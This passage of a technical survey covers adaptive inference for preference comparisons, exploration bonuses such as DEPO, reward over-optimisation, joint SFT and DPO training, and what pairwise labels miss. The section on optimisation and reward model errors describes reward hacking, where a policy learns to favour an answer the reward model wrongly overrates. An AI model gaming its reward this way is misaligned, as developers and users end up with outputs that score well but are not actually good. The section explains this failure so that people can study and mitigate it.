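A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Constructing one requires knowing how the estimates are distributed, which an error bound does not provide. The usual interval assumes that the distribution is a bell curve. With adaptive data, the standard way to justify this assumption is to show that the sampling rule is stable. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) calls a rule stable if the number of samples of each option settles close to a fixed, growing sequence.

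An unstable rule might give an option 90% of the samples in one run and 10% in another because of a few early results. The precision of an estimate then depends on luck. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) notes that the estimate's distribution may not be a bell curve, and then ordinary confidence intervals can miss the truth too often. Ties between options are a common cause of instability. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), earlier work proved that two popular rules are stable when one option is uniquely best. That condition is hard to meet with language models, which often produce several answers that are about equally good.

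Wider intervals are one remedy. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), they must be wider by a factor of order √(d log T) to cover the worst case, for d features and T rounds. With 10 features and 5,000 rounds, that factor is about 9, ignoring constants.

Stability doesn't fully remove the bias either. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, a stable rule that picks the option with the highest average plus a margin for uncertainty. Measured in standard errors, the bias after T rounds of any option that isn't uniquely best shrinks only like 1/√(log T), so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million reduces it by just 29%. However, the bias is already small at 10,000 rounds, where their formula gives about 0.06 standard errors for two equally good options with coin-flip outcomes. The bias distorts one-sided tests but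 largely cancels in two-sided ones, so instability seems the more serious problem in practice.

### A method with both guarantees

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, prove both a regret bound and valid confidence intervals when preference pairs are chosen adaptively. Their method compares a fixed list of n items, such as language models. A vector x of d numbers describes each prompt, and each item i has its own unknown vector θ_i. The item's score on a prompt is the weighted sum x·θ_i, so an item can be strong on some prompts and weak on others. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

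The method has two stages:

1. *Epsilon-greedy.* In round t, the system compares a random pair with probability 1/t^α. Otherwise it takes the item with the highest estimated score for the current prompt and compares it with a random opponent. If α is 1/4, the chance of a random pair is 50% in round 16 and 27% in round 200.
2. *Exploitation.* After a set number of rounds, the system always compares the apparent best item with a random opponent.

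After every round, the system refits all the vectors to all the labels so far. The proof follows the noise-and-information argument above, but the information is now a matrix that depends on the system's earlier choices. Lu and colleagues assume that few prompts have a near tie between the top two items. A slightly wrong estimate then changes the system's choice on only a few prompts, so the information stays close to what perfect choices would have produced. A matrix version of the martingale argument controls the remaining randomness.

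Once the second stage is long enough, the average regret per round is of order √(log T / T), so quadrupling the number of rounds cuts it by slightly less than half. This regret counts only the item the system believes is best, so the bound leaves out the burden on a user who also has to read the random opponent's answer.

To build confidence intervals, Lu and colleagues first correct the fitted vectors for the bias that fitting introduces. As the numbers of rounds and items both grow, the distribution of the corrected estimates approaches a bell curve with a known spread. In simulations with 5 and 10 items, the intervals' coverage approached 95% as data accumulated. Wang and colleagues list epsilon-greedy among the unstable rules, but this result probably holds because of the assumptions about prompts. Lu and colleagues assume that near-ties are rare and that every item is best on a reasonable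 share of prompts, so each item's share of the comparisons becomes predictable.

Those assumptions are restrictive. Scores must be linear in known features, the list of items must be finite, and each prompt must be independent of everything before it. In a test on 100 anatomy questions with GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4o mini ranked above four other models. The ranking rule placed one model above another only if it led on more than 95% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every item is sometimes best. The theorem also requires a very long first stage, whose length, if every pair can be compared, grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of items. For five items that is about 40 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the anatomy test used 3,000. The method still did well, so the required length is probably far greater than necessary, but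 the proof does not cover the experiment.

Ranking a few fixed models is also easier than training one, because a model in training keeps producing answers that nobody has compared.

### Paying the model to explore

An exploration bonus raises an answer's estimated value when there is little data on it, which helps good answers that lose early. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bonus of 1/√(N + λ), where N is how often the answer has appeared and λ is a small constant. If λ is 1, a new answer gets a bonus of 1 and an answer that has appeared 99 times gets 0.1. Long answers almost never recur word for word, so a small network estimates the count.

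Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace counts with features. Their method, DEPO, works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each answer into a vector of 512 numbers. Subtracting one answer's vector from the other's gives the pair's vector, ψ.
2. A matrix V records which directions past comparisons have covered. It starts as λ times the identity matrix and grows by ψψᵀ with every pair.
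3. The uncertainty about a pair is b = γ√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where γ sets the scale.
4. Training maximises the usual DPO log-likelihood plus α times the sum, over past pairs, of σ(β × log-ratio + b). The log-ratio belongs to one of the two answers in the pair.

For example, suppose there are two features, λ = γ = 1, and 99 past pairs differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. V then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair that differs by one unit in only the first feature has b = 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in only the second has b = 1.

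The extra term in step 4 raises the probability of the sampled answer whether it won or lost. Because σ is steepest at zero, adding b strengthens this effect for answers that have become less likely since training began and weakens it for answers that have become more likely. The bonus therefore partly protects answers that training has made unlikely based on little evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO on chat with Llama-3-8B and on programming with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In the programming test, running the code determined the preferences. POPO is an earlier method with a bonus but no b.

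| Training (three rounds) | AlpacaEval score | Code: easy (%) | Code: medium (%) | Code: hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Online DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

On chat, plain on-policy sampling accounts for about 83% of DEPO's total gain. On easy programming problems it accounts for less than a quarter.

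It's less clear that b explains DEPO's lead over POPO. The default settings scale b to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the strength of the push by at most about 2%. Small changes may add up over three rounds, and DEPO's pairs did cover the features more evenly than the other methods' pairs. But DEPO's lead on chat is only 1.4 points, and the programming results have no error estimates.

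The theory behind the adaptive bonus also doesn't show that varied data reduces regret by more than logarithmic factors. With linear rewards and a finite list of candidate reward functions, Zhang and colleagues prove that total regret grows no faster than about √T. They claim a tighter bound for varied data, with the exploration term falling from d√T to √(dT/κ), where κ is a lower limit on the average squared size of ψ in every direction. But they also assume that ψ has length at most 1, so its average squares in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. This means κ cannot exceed 1/d, so √(dT/κ) is never smaller than d√T.

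The KL penalty gives a theoretical reason why plain sampling does so well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty keeps every answer's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference model, so it never completely stops trying an answer that the reference model gives. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that total regret, measured against the best penalised policy, grows only like log T without any bonus. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

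The bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at the β of 1 used in the simulations and about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. Even with only six possible answers in the simulations, plain sampling had slightly higher regret than the bonus methods. So the KL penalty provides some exploration by itself, and on-policy training improves coverage over time, but neither helps much when good answers are extremely rare at the start. DEPO's practical bonus doesn't directly solve that problem either, because it is computed only on answers the model has already produced.

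### Optimisation seeks out the reward model's errors

Adaptive sampling makes the average option look worse than it is, but the option with the highest score tends to look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true value of 0, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 3.2 on average, all of it error. With ten answers it would average about 1.5, so the average error in the top score grows with the number of answers compared.

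Optimisation moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent when the reward model was trained, which Liu and colleagues describe as a change of distribution. This is the central statistical problem in reward hacking, and high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule it out. Suppose a strange kind of answer has probability 0.0001 under the reference model, and the reward model scores it 10 when it deserves 0 like everything else. At most 0.02% of held-out pairs will contain such an answer, so the error barely affects measured accuracy. With β at 1, the best policy for this reward model multiplies the answer's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, and gives it 69% of the time.

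Fresh human labels can correct the error, because the strange answer now appears often and labelers keep preferring the other answer. A developer who can't collect fresh labels has to make the reward model harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues describe two methods, a reward ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, and an uncertainty penalty, which replaces the score r with r − λs, where s measures the uncertainty in the models' scores.

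If one of five reward models gives the strange answer a score of 10 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2, and the policy's probability of giving that answer drops from 69% to 0.07%. The standard deviation of the five scores is 4, so subtracting λ times the standard deviation, with λ = 1, lowers the score to −2. But if all five models make the same mistake, the average stays at 10, the standard deviation is zero, and neither averaging nor the penalty helps. Models trained on the same comparisons could easily share errors such as overrating long answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

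The penalty subtracts uncertainty from an answer's estimated reward, whereas an exploration bonus adds it. The bonus is useful if somebody will then label the uncertain answers the model tries, but the penalty makes more sense when the model is about to be released and no more labels will be collected.

### Where the proofs stop

None of these theorems covers a neural policy trained in the usual way. They assume fixed features or a finite set of candidate functions, and they concern the exact best fit to the data, which gradient training may not find. A neural network's features also change during training, so a record of which directions past comparisons covered can go out of date. DEPO avoids this by freezing the features, but its bonus then measures novelty relative to the starting model's features. Reinforcement learning theory more broadly has a similar gap. In *Statistical Foundations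 of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write that sharp and complete results exist "only in relatively basic settings", and they mostly study problems with finitely many states and actions.

Reusing old comparisons is sometimes safe. Lu and colleagues refit to all past data in every round, and the martingale argument still holds because the system chose each pair before receiving its label. The argument fails if labels influence which old pairs stay in the dataset. For example, if a developer discards pairs where the labeller's choice differs from the current model's prediction, the remaining deviations no longer average zero. Old data from an unknown selection process raises the same concern.

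A changing pool of annotators causes a different problem, because the argument holds only if each pair has one fixed win probability. Suppose early annotators prefer a style of answer 70% of the time and later ones 40%. If most comparisons of that style happened early, the estimate will be close to 70%, and more data from the same period won't correct it. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that preferences may differ between people and change from one deployment to the next. Deliberately false labels also violate the assumption of a fixed win probability.

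A developer who needs a reliable win rate can avoid most of these difficulties by setting some comparisons aside. A random rule fixed in advance should select the prompts and pairs for this set, and training should never use their labels. Nie and colleagues consider such held-out data as a simple remedy for adaptive bias. However, it leaves fewer labels for training, and the measured win rate applies only to the model and labellers at the time, so each new round of training needs a new set.

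## Should supervised fine-tuning and preference training be done together?

In the standard recipe, SFT ends before preference training begins, and the demonstrations are not used again. Separate stages are convenient because demonstrations and comparisons have different formats and often come from different people. But both stages adjust the same weights, so preference training can undo some of what the model learned from the demonstrations.

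### How a second stage undoes the first

Suppose a model has a single weight t, and its loss is (t − 1)² on the demonstrations and (t + 1)² on the preferences. Training on the demonstrations takes t to 1. Training on the preferences then takes it to −1, where the two losses are 4 and 0, an average of 2. Joint training minimises the average of the two losses, which is t² + 1, so it ends at t = 0 with an average loss of 1.

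No value of t minimizes both losses here, but forgetting can happen even when a perfect solution exists. Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The first loss is (x − 1)² and the second is (x + y)², so x = 1 and y = −1 makes both zero. The first stage moves x to 1 and leaves y at 0. The second stage lowers both weights equally until x + y = 0, and stops at x = 0.5 and y = −0.5. The second loss is now zero, but the first has risen from 0 to 0.25. Training on both losses together would have reached x = 1 and y = −1.

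*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty cannot prevent this forgetting, because it keeps the policy close to the SFT model only on the prompts in the preference data. The demonstrations usually answer other prompts, where the penalty doesn't measure how far the policy drifts.

In the one-weight example, stopping the second stage early would have given the same result as joint training, because t passes through 0 on its way from 1 to −1. A model with billions of weights may not pass through the best compromise, but a well-chosen stopping point could still recover part of what two-stage training loses. A fair test of joint training therefore has to tune the length of the second stage.

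### A gap that more training doesn't close

Fernando and colleagues prove that training with DPO and then SFT can fail to converge to the best compromise between the two objectives. They measure a model by λ × (DPO loss) + (1 − λ) × (SFT loss), where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on preferences. They assume that an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features. Under this assumption, on some datasets, DPO followed by an equally long run of SFT ends with a loss at least a constant above the minimum, for any λ and any sufficiently long training.

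The proof builds such a dataset from one preference pair and one demonstration, with different prompts. The model has a single weight θ. Raising θ makes the demonstrated answer more likely and the preferred answer less likely. DPO drives θ far below zero, and SFT then brings it back to zero or above. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss is lowest at θ = −5 and is at least 0.25 higher whenever θ is zero or above.

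This result shows what can happen when the data is built to conflict. The analysis is also of DPO followed by SFT, the order that applies when somebody fine-tunes an already aligned model, possibly weakening its safety behaviour. Developers usually run SFT first, and Fernando and colleagues prove nothing about that order.

In the same example, DPO can also undo SFT when the two are run in the usual order. Let θ start at 0, where the demonstrated answer has a probability of 50%, and let SFT raise it to some value R. DPO then takes the SFT model as its reference. With β at 1, its loss falls as θ moves down from R in exactly the way that the SFT loss fell as θ moved up from 0. The same number of equal-sized steps therefore takes θ back to 0 and the demonstrated answer back to 50%. If R is large, stopping halfway would have left both losses nearly as low as possible. The example is still an extreme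 one, because a single weight controls two unrelated prompts.

### Alternating between the two losses

The direct remedy is to minimise the weighted sum of both losses at every step. This requires holding the calculations for both losses in memory, and it increased running time by up to 58% in Fernando and colleagues' tests. Their two algorithms avoid most of this overhead by updating on only one loss at a time.

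ALRIGHT chooses the loss at random:

1. Pick λ, the importance of preferences.
2. At each step, choose DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise.
3. Draw a batch from the matching dataset and update the model on that loss alone.

On average, these updates follow the weighted sum. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected distance from the best compromise after T steps is at most of order log T / √T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts that bound by a factor of about 6.7.

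MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that is further from its best value:

1. Train separately on each loss to estimate the lowest value it can reach.
2. At each step, measure how far each loss is above its lowest value. Multiply the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
3. Update the model on the loss with the larger result.
4. To save computing, measure both losses only every ten steps or so. In between, use the stored values and refresh only the one that was just trained.

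Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.5 with a best value of 0.3, and the SFT loss is 1.3 with a best value of 1.0. The weighted gap is 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the next update uses SFT.

Fernando and colleagues tested both on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 wrote the demonstration answers, and the comparisons came from a dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against the answers people had preferred in that dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Sequential training here ran in the usual order, SFT and then DPO, with four passes over the data. These were divided between the two stages 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3 to match the three values of λ.

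| Training | Win rate (%), λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | MMLU (%), λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

All the joint methods beat sequential training on win rate, by 19 to 31 points. On MMLU they ranged from 0.8 points worse to 2.8 points better, with no clear pattern.

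The largest gain is on preference prompts, which is surprising because sequential training ended with DPO and should have done well there. This is probably because the win rate mostly measures how much of GPT-4's style survived. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks." The ALRIGHT model gave a tidy list of gear. This looks like forgetting of the demonstrations, but a GPT-4 judge may exaggerate its importance. The joint methods also had a rule for stopping early, based on an earlier ALRIGHT run, while sequential training always ran its full schedule.

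The experiments with Pythia-1B show the effect of training order more clearly. In both orders, the model ended up favouring the loss it trained on last. When DPO came first, this happened even with five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. In the usual order, with SFT first, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT matched or beat sequential training on the SFT loss and on the combined distance from both optima, but sequential training reached a lower DPO loss. A developer who treats SFT as a warm-up and cares only about the preferences might therefore be content with the usual order.

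### Forgetting is uneven

A second stage also doesn't always damage the first. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference objective and then on another, for four datasets and in both orders. Both stages were preference training, so the study bears only indirectly on SFT, but it measures the same kind of forgetting. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change.

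| Dataset | Objective trained first | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 85.1 | 87.8 |
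| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 |

Five of the eight scores fell, though none as low as 50%, and the other three rose slightly. The UltraFeedback objectives overlap so much that training on instruction-following alone brought the honesty score to 84.3%. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF persisted because its training signal was very strong.

Averages can hide some of the damage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled, but the share of pairs above the baseline fell by ten percentage points. With the same training order on HH-RLHF, only 39% of helpfulness pairs improved, and the pairs the model had been most confident about lost the most.

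Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second objective directly opposed the first. They compared the directions in which the two losses would change the weights and found them almost perpendicular in every case. They suggest that earlier preferences fade through indirect drift or because the model no longer sees the earlier data, though they call this evidence suggestive. If the cause is the missing data, occasional training on it should help, and ALRIGHT does roughly that.

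### An SFT term as a guard

A second argument for combining the losses has nothing to do with forgetting. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that an SFT term can act as a guard against reward over-optimisation. It sets up a contest between the policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function. The adversary picks r to minimise

L(r) + η × [average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

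where L(r) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and η sets how hard the adversary works against the policy. The developer then picks the policy that does best in this worst case. If the comparisons contain little evidence about some strange answer, the adversary can lower its reward without fitting the data any worse, so the policy gains nothing by giving it.

This turns into an SFT loss in a few lines. Suppose that the reward can be fixed first and the policy chosen second without changing the outcome, which requires some technical conditions. The best policy for a given reward then scores β log Z, its average reward minus the KL penalty. From the DPO derivation, the reward of a baseline answer b is β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) + β log Z. Subtracting it cancels the Z terms and leaves −β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)). Writing L(r) as the DPO loss gives a total of

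DPO loss − ηβ × log π(b), averaged over baseline answers, plus a constant

The second term is the SFT loss on the baseline's answers, with weight ηβ. If the baseline is the policy that wrote the preferred answers, this term keeps training the model to imitate those answers during DPO.

The SFT term corrects DPO's tendency to make both answers less likely. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −1 and −4 gave the same DPO loss, 0.55, as log-ratios of +2 and −1. Adding an SFT term on the winner with a weight of 0.1 changes the totals to 0.65 and 0.35, so training now favours the second case, in which the winner becomes more likely. The SFT term also rules out the earlier toy failure, in which DPO favoured an answer that nobody had compared.

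Preference data contains preferred answers, so a developer can add this term to the second stage without changing the first. The argument therefore supports mixing the losses but not merging the stages. The term also protects what the policy learned from the original demonstrations only as far as they resemble the baseline's answers, and weighting it heavily would limit the policy to the quality of those answers.

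*ORPO* (2024) does merge the stages. Odds ratio preference optimization trains a pretrained model directly on preference pairs, with no reference model. Its loss has two parts. The first is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, where the odds are P / (1 − P) and P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The second part is

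−log σ(log[odds(winner) / odds(loser)])

multiplied by a constant that sets its weight. For example, if P is 0.5 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, the odds are 1 and 0.25. Their ratio is 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss from this part is 0.22. The SFT part alone could raise the probability of rejected answers too, since they often resemble the preferred ones, and the odds term counteracts this.

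A reward model consistently scored ORPO's answers higher than those from SFT and RLHF, and ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size. Two 7-billion-parameter versions based on Mistral scored 11.3% and 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than some larger chat models of the time. The paper acknowledges that it compared ORPO with few other preference methods. ORPO also takes its demonstrations from the preference pairs, so it cannot balance a separate set of expert answers against them. The results show that training in one stage can work, but give little evidence about whether it is better when both kinds of data are available.

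### Joint training with checkable rewards

Most recent work on merging the stages concerns reasoning tasks, where a program checks the final answer. SFT trains the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct solutions. The two seem complementary because reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model never solves, and demonstrations can cover those problems.

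Simply adding the two objectives often hurts performance. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining them, including its own method, BRIDGE. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
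| Weighted sum | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The weighted sum did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all three models. An identity in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* may explain why. SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which only the exact demonstrated answer earns a reward, and that reward is 1 divided by the answer's current probability, so it is larger for less likely answers. SFT therefore still pushes a model at full strength towards the demonstrator's wording, even when the model already solves the problem in its own way.

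BRIDGE tries to keep only the supervision that helps. It adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the main model and trains them for a different purpose. The method is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrations and a batch of problems.
2. Update the main weights on a weighted sum of the SFT and reinforcement learning objectives.
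3. Update a second copy of the main weights using reinforcement learning alone.
4. Update the adapter to improve its fit to the demonstrations and to widen the reward gap between the jointly trained weights and the copy.

The adapter thus learns to make joint training more useful than reinforcement learning alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the adapter's objective from the Qwen3-8B run, accuracy fell from 49.9% to 40.3%, about the same as with the weighted sum.

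BRIDGE took 6.9 hours on the smaller Qwen model and 33.5 hours on the larger, while the two-stage pipeline took 12.3 and 39.1 hours. The two-stage pipeline was slow partly because SFT on long solutions made the model write long answers. BRIDGE used 29% more memory per device than the two-stage pipeline on the smaller model and 11% more on the larger.

The accuracy gains are less certain than they appear from the averages. On Qwen3-8B, BRIDGE led the next best method, a more elaborate weighting scheme called CHORD, by 4.0 points. Half of that lead came from a benchmark of 40 competition problems, where BRIDGE solved four more than CHORD. On MATH500, the largest of the three benchmarks with standard school-competition problems, the two-stage pipeline scored slightly higher than BRIDGE.

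These results may not carry over to human preferences, and Chen and colleagues did not study open-ended writing with subjective rewards. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, BRIDGE lost only 3 points, while reinforcement learning alone lost 18. Random flips shrink the reward gap in step 4 without changing its sign. But a reward model's errors are often systematic, such as scoring long answers too highly. An adapter trained to widen the gap in measured reward could select the demonstrations that teach the model to write long answers.

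### Keeping two stages but changing the first

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the two-stage pipeline. It found that bugs in widely used training software had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers on combined training. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning matched or beat the scores those papers had reported for their own methods. A version with 50 reinforcement learning steps instead of 500 still beat all the combined methods on mathematics and used less computation.

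BRIDGE's two-stage baseline needs the same check, though this doesn't directly refute BRIDGE. Small gains across this literature are also less credible, because the same faulty software can produce the same misleading result in many independent studies.

A correctly implemented SFT stage can still prepare a model poorly for reinforcement learning. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. The ranking of the variants changed considerably between the two stages. For Qwen3-1.7B, the variant that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning.

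*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how this can happen in a controlled experiment. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught Qwen2.5-1.5B an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others asked for the unknown starting number. They trained one model only on solutions that worked forwards, another only on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems after SFT. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model reached about 60%, the backward-only model about 50%, and the mixed model at least 95%.

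Before reinforcement learning, the mixed model chose its method at random and often picked the awkward one. Reinforcement learning taught it which method suited each problem. The other two models had only one method each, and no new method emerged during training. A model's score after SFT therefore doesn't measure the range of approaches it can still try, which matters for the next stage.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEAR, changes the weight of each token in a demonstration. A demonstration often continues in a way that the model being trained almost never would. The model will rarely produce such continuations during reinforcement learning, so learning to start them is of little use. PEAR multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model being trained assigns to the rest of the demonstration, divided by the probability assigned by the model that wrote it. This weight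 is a product of one ratio for each later token, and PEAR limits each ratio to keep the product stable. One unlikely token can reduce the weight by at most about 8%, but 50 in a row can reduce it to about 2% of its original value.

After the same reinforcement learning, PEAR raised average mathematics accuracy from 39% to 44% for Qwen3-4B and from 36% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. Weighting each token only by its own ratio, without considering later tokens, lowered accuracy for both models. PEAR needs token probabilities from the model that wrote the demonstrations, though probabilities from a similar model can be used instead. Text written by people has no such probabilities, so applying PEAR to human demonstrations would require using a model's probabilities as a substitute.

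Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIFT* that ordinary SFT pushes the demonstrated token's probability towards 100%, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to explore. GIFT multiplies the demonstrated token's original probability by exp(β), rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. (This β is separate from the one in the KL penalty.) After reinforcement learning, GIFT averaged 59.6% on six reasoning benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, against 55.1% for ordinary SFT and 56.7% for LUFFY, the better of two combined methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 39.1%, against 34.1% for ordinary SFT. On tests outside mathematics and programming, the combined methods scored very slightly higher than GIFT.

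The explanation for these gains is doubtful, at least for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues set β to 20 for that model, which gives a token with an original probability of 1% a target of 99.99998%. This is practically the same as ordinary SFT. Almost half of the gain came from two competition tests with only 30 problems each. For Llama, they set β to 10, which gives the same token a target of 99.6%. The difference from ordinary SFT is still small, but it is a more plausible explanation for the gains.

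These papers support designing SFT around the next stage more strongly than they support any particular way of doing it. Their main results, like BRIDGE's, rely on checkable rewards, so the question remains almost as open as before for human preferences.

### A fair comparison

The existing studies change too many things at once to settle the matter. Joint methods keep showing the model its demonstrations, but they also stop at different points, use different amounts of computing and sometimes face a faulty baseline. A better test would start from one pretrained model, with one set of human demonstrations and one set of human comparisons, and give each of these methods the same total computing budget:

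- SFT followed by preference training, with the length of both stages tuned
- the same pipeline with an SFT term on the preferred answers in the second stage
- the same pipeline with some of the original demonstrations mixed into the second stage
- alternating training from the start, as in ALRIGHT

The budget would have to include tuning and preliminary runs, such as those MAXRIGHT needs to find its best values. People who had not labelled the training data would compare the final models from several runs, at more than one model size, on new prompts of both kinds.

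Mixing old demonstrations into preference training might work as well as alternating between the two kinds of training from the start. This seems the most likely outcome, because early stopping and continued practice would each remove much of the forgetting in the examples above. Developers could then keep their two stages and stop discarding the first dataset. If alternating worked clearly better, that would be stronger evidence that separating the stages is itself harmful.

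## What is lost when people only choose between two answers?

A better training procedure cannot recover information that the labels never contained. A choice between two answers does not show how much better the winner was. When a developer pools choices from many people, the totals can also hide that those people want different things. Fitting one score to each answer rules out some patterns of preference, such as a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

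### How much better was the winner?

Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on only three prompts. Model A's answer to one prompt is worth 10 units more than model B's because it avoids a dangerous medical error. Model B's answers to the other two are worth 1 unit more each because their wording is tidier. The developer would pick B by counting wins, even though A's answers are worth 8 units more in total.

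Economists call data ordinal if it records only which option is better, and cardinal if it also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always pick the best model. They assume that the developer has preferences over whole models that cover every pair and contain no cycles. These preferences must not jump when a model changes slightly, or reverse when both models are mixed with the same third one. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of the average reward of its answers.

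The proof uses two developers who agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter. One prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. Their ordinal datasets are identical, however large, so any algorithm picks the same model for both and disappoints one of them.

This is a worst-case result. If some achievable model gave the best answer to every prompt, the developer would face no trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a DPO run and found that the loss was higher at the end than at the start for 27 of 100 validation prompts. Some of those increases may reflect poor generalisation instead of a real conflict, but it seems unlikely that training can improve everything at once.

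### Inferring strength from disagreement

The theorem assumes that each comparison always gets the same label. Real labels vary, and a defender of ordinary comparisons can reply that the Bradley–Terry model uses this variation to measure strength of preference, because a larger majority implies a larger lead in score. A lead of 10 would produce only about one dissenting label in 22,000, but a developer could still measure it through a chain of intermediate answers, each 1 unit better than the last.

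This works if the random error in people's judgements is the same size, in units of value, for every comparison. Whitfill and Slocum give a case where it isn't. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two improvements get similar Bradley–Terry leads because agreement measures how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. Their other objection, that most datasets contain only one label per pair, seems weaker, since a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs.

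*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split can arise in three ways: everyone is unsure and chooses at random, half the people firmly prefer each answer, or everyone sees a tie but has to pick one. Bradley–Terry gives the two answers equal scores in all three cases.

Researchers could tell these situations apart by asking some people the same question twice and by letting people abstain. If labels from different people disagree 50% of the time but repeated labels from one person disagree only 10% of the time, the 40-point difference comes from lasting differences between people. Abstentions would show how many people see no winner. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that a person's second label is a fresh judgement. Someone who chose at random and then repeated that choice from memory would appear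 to have a firm opinion.

### Asking for a price

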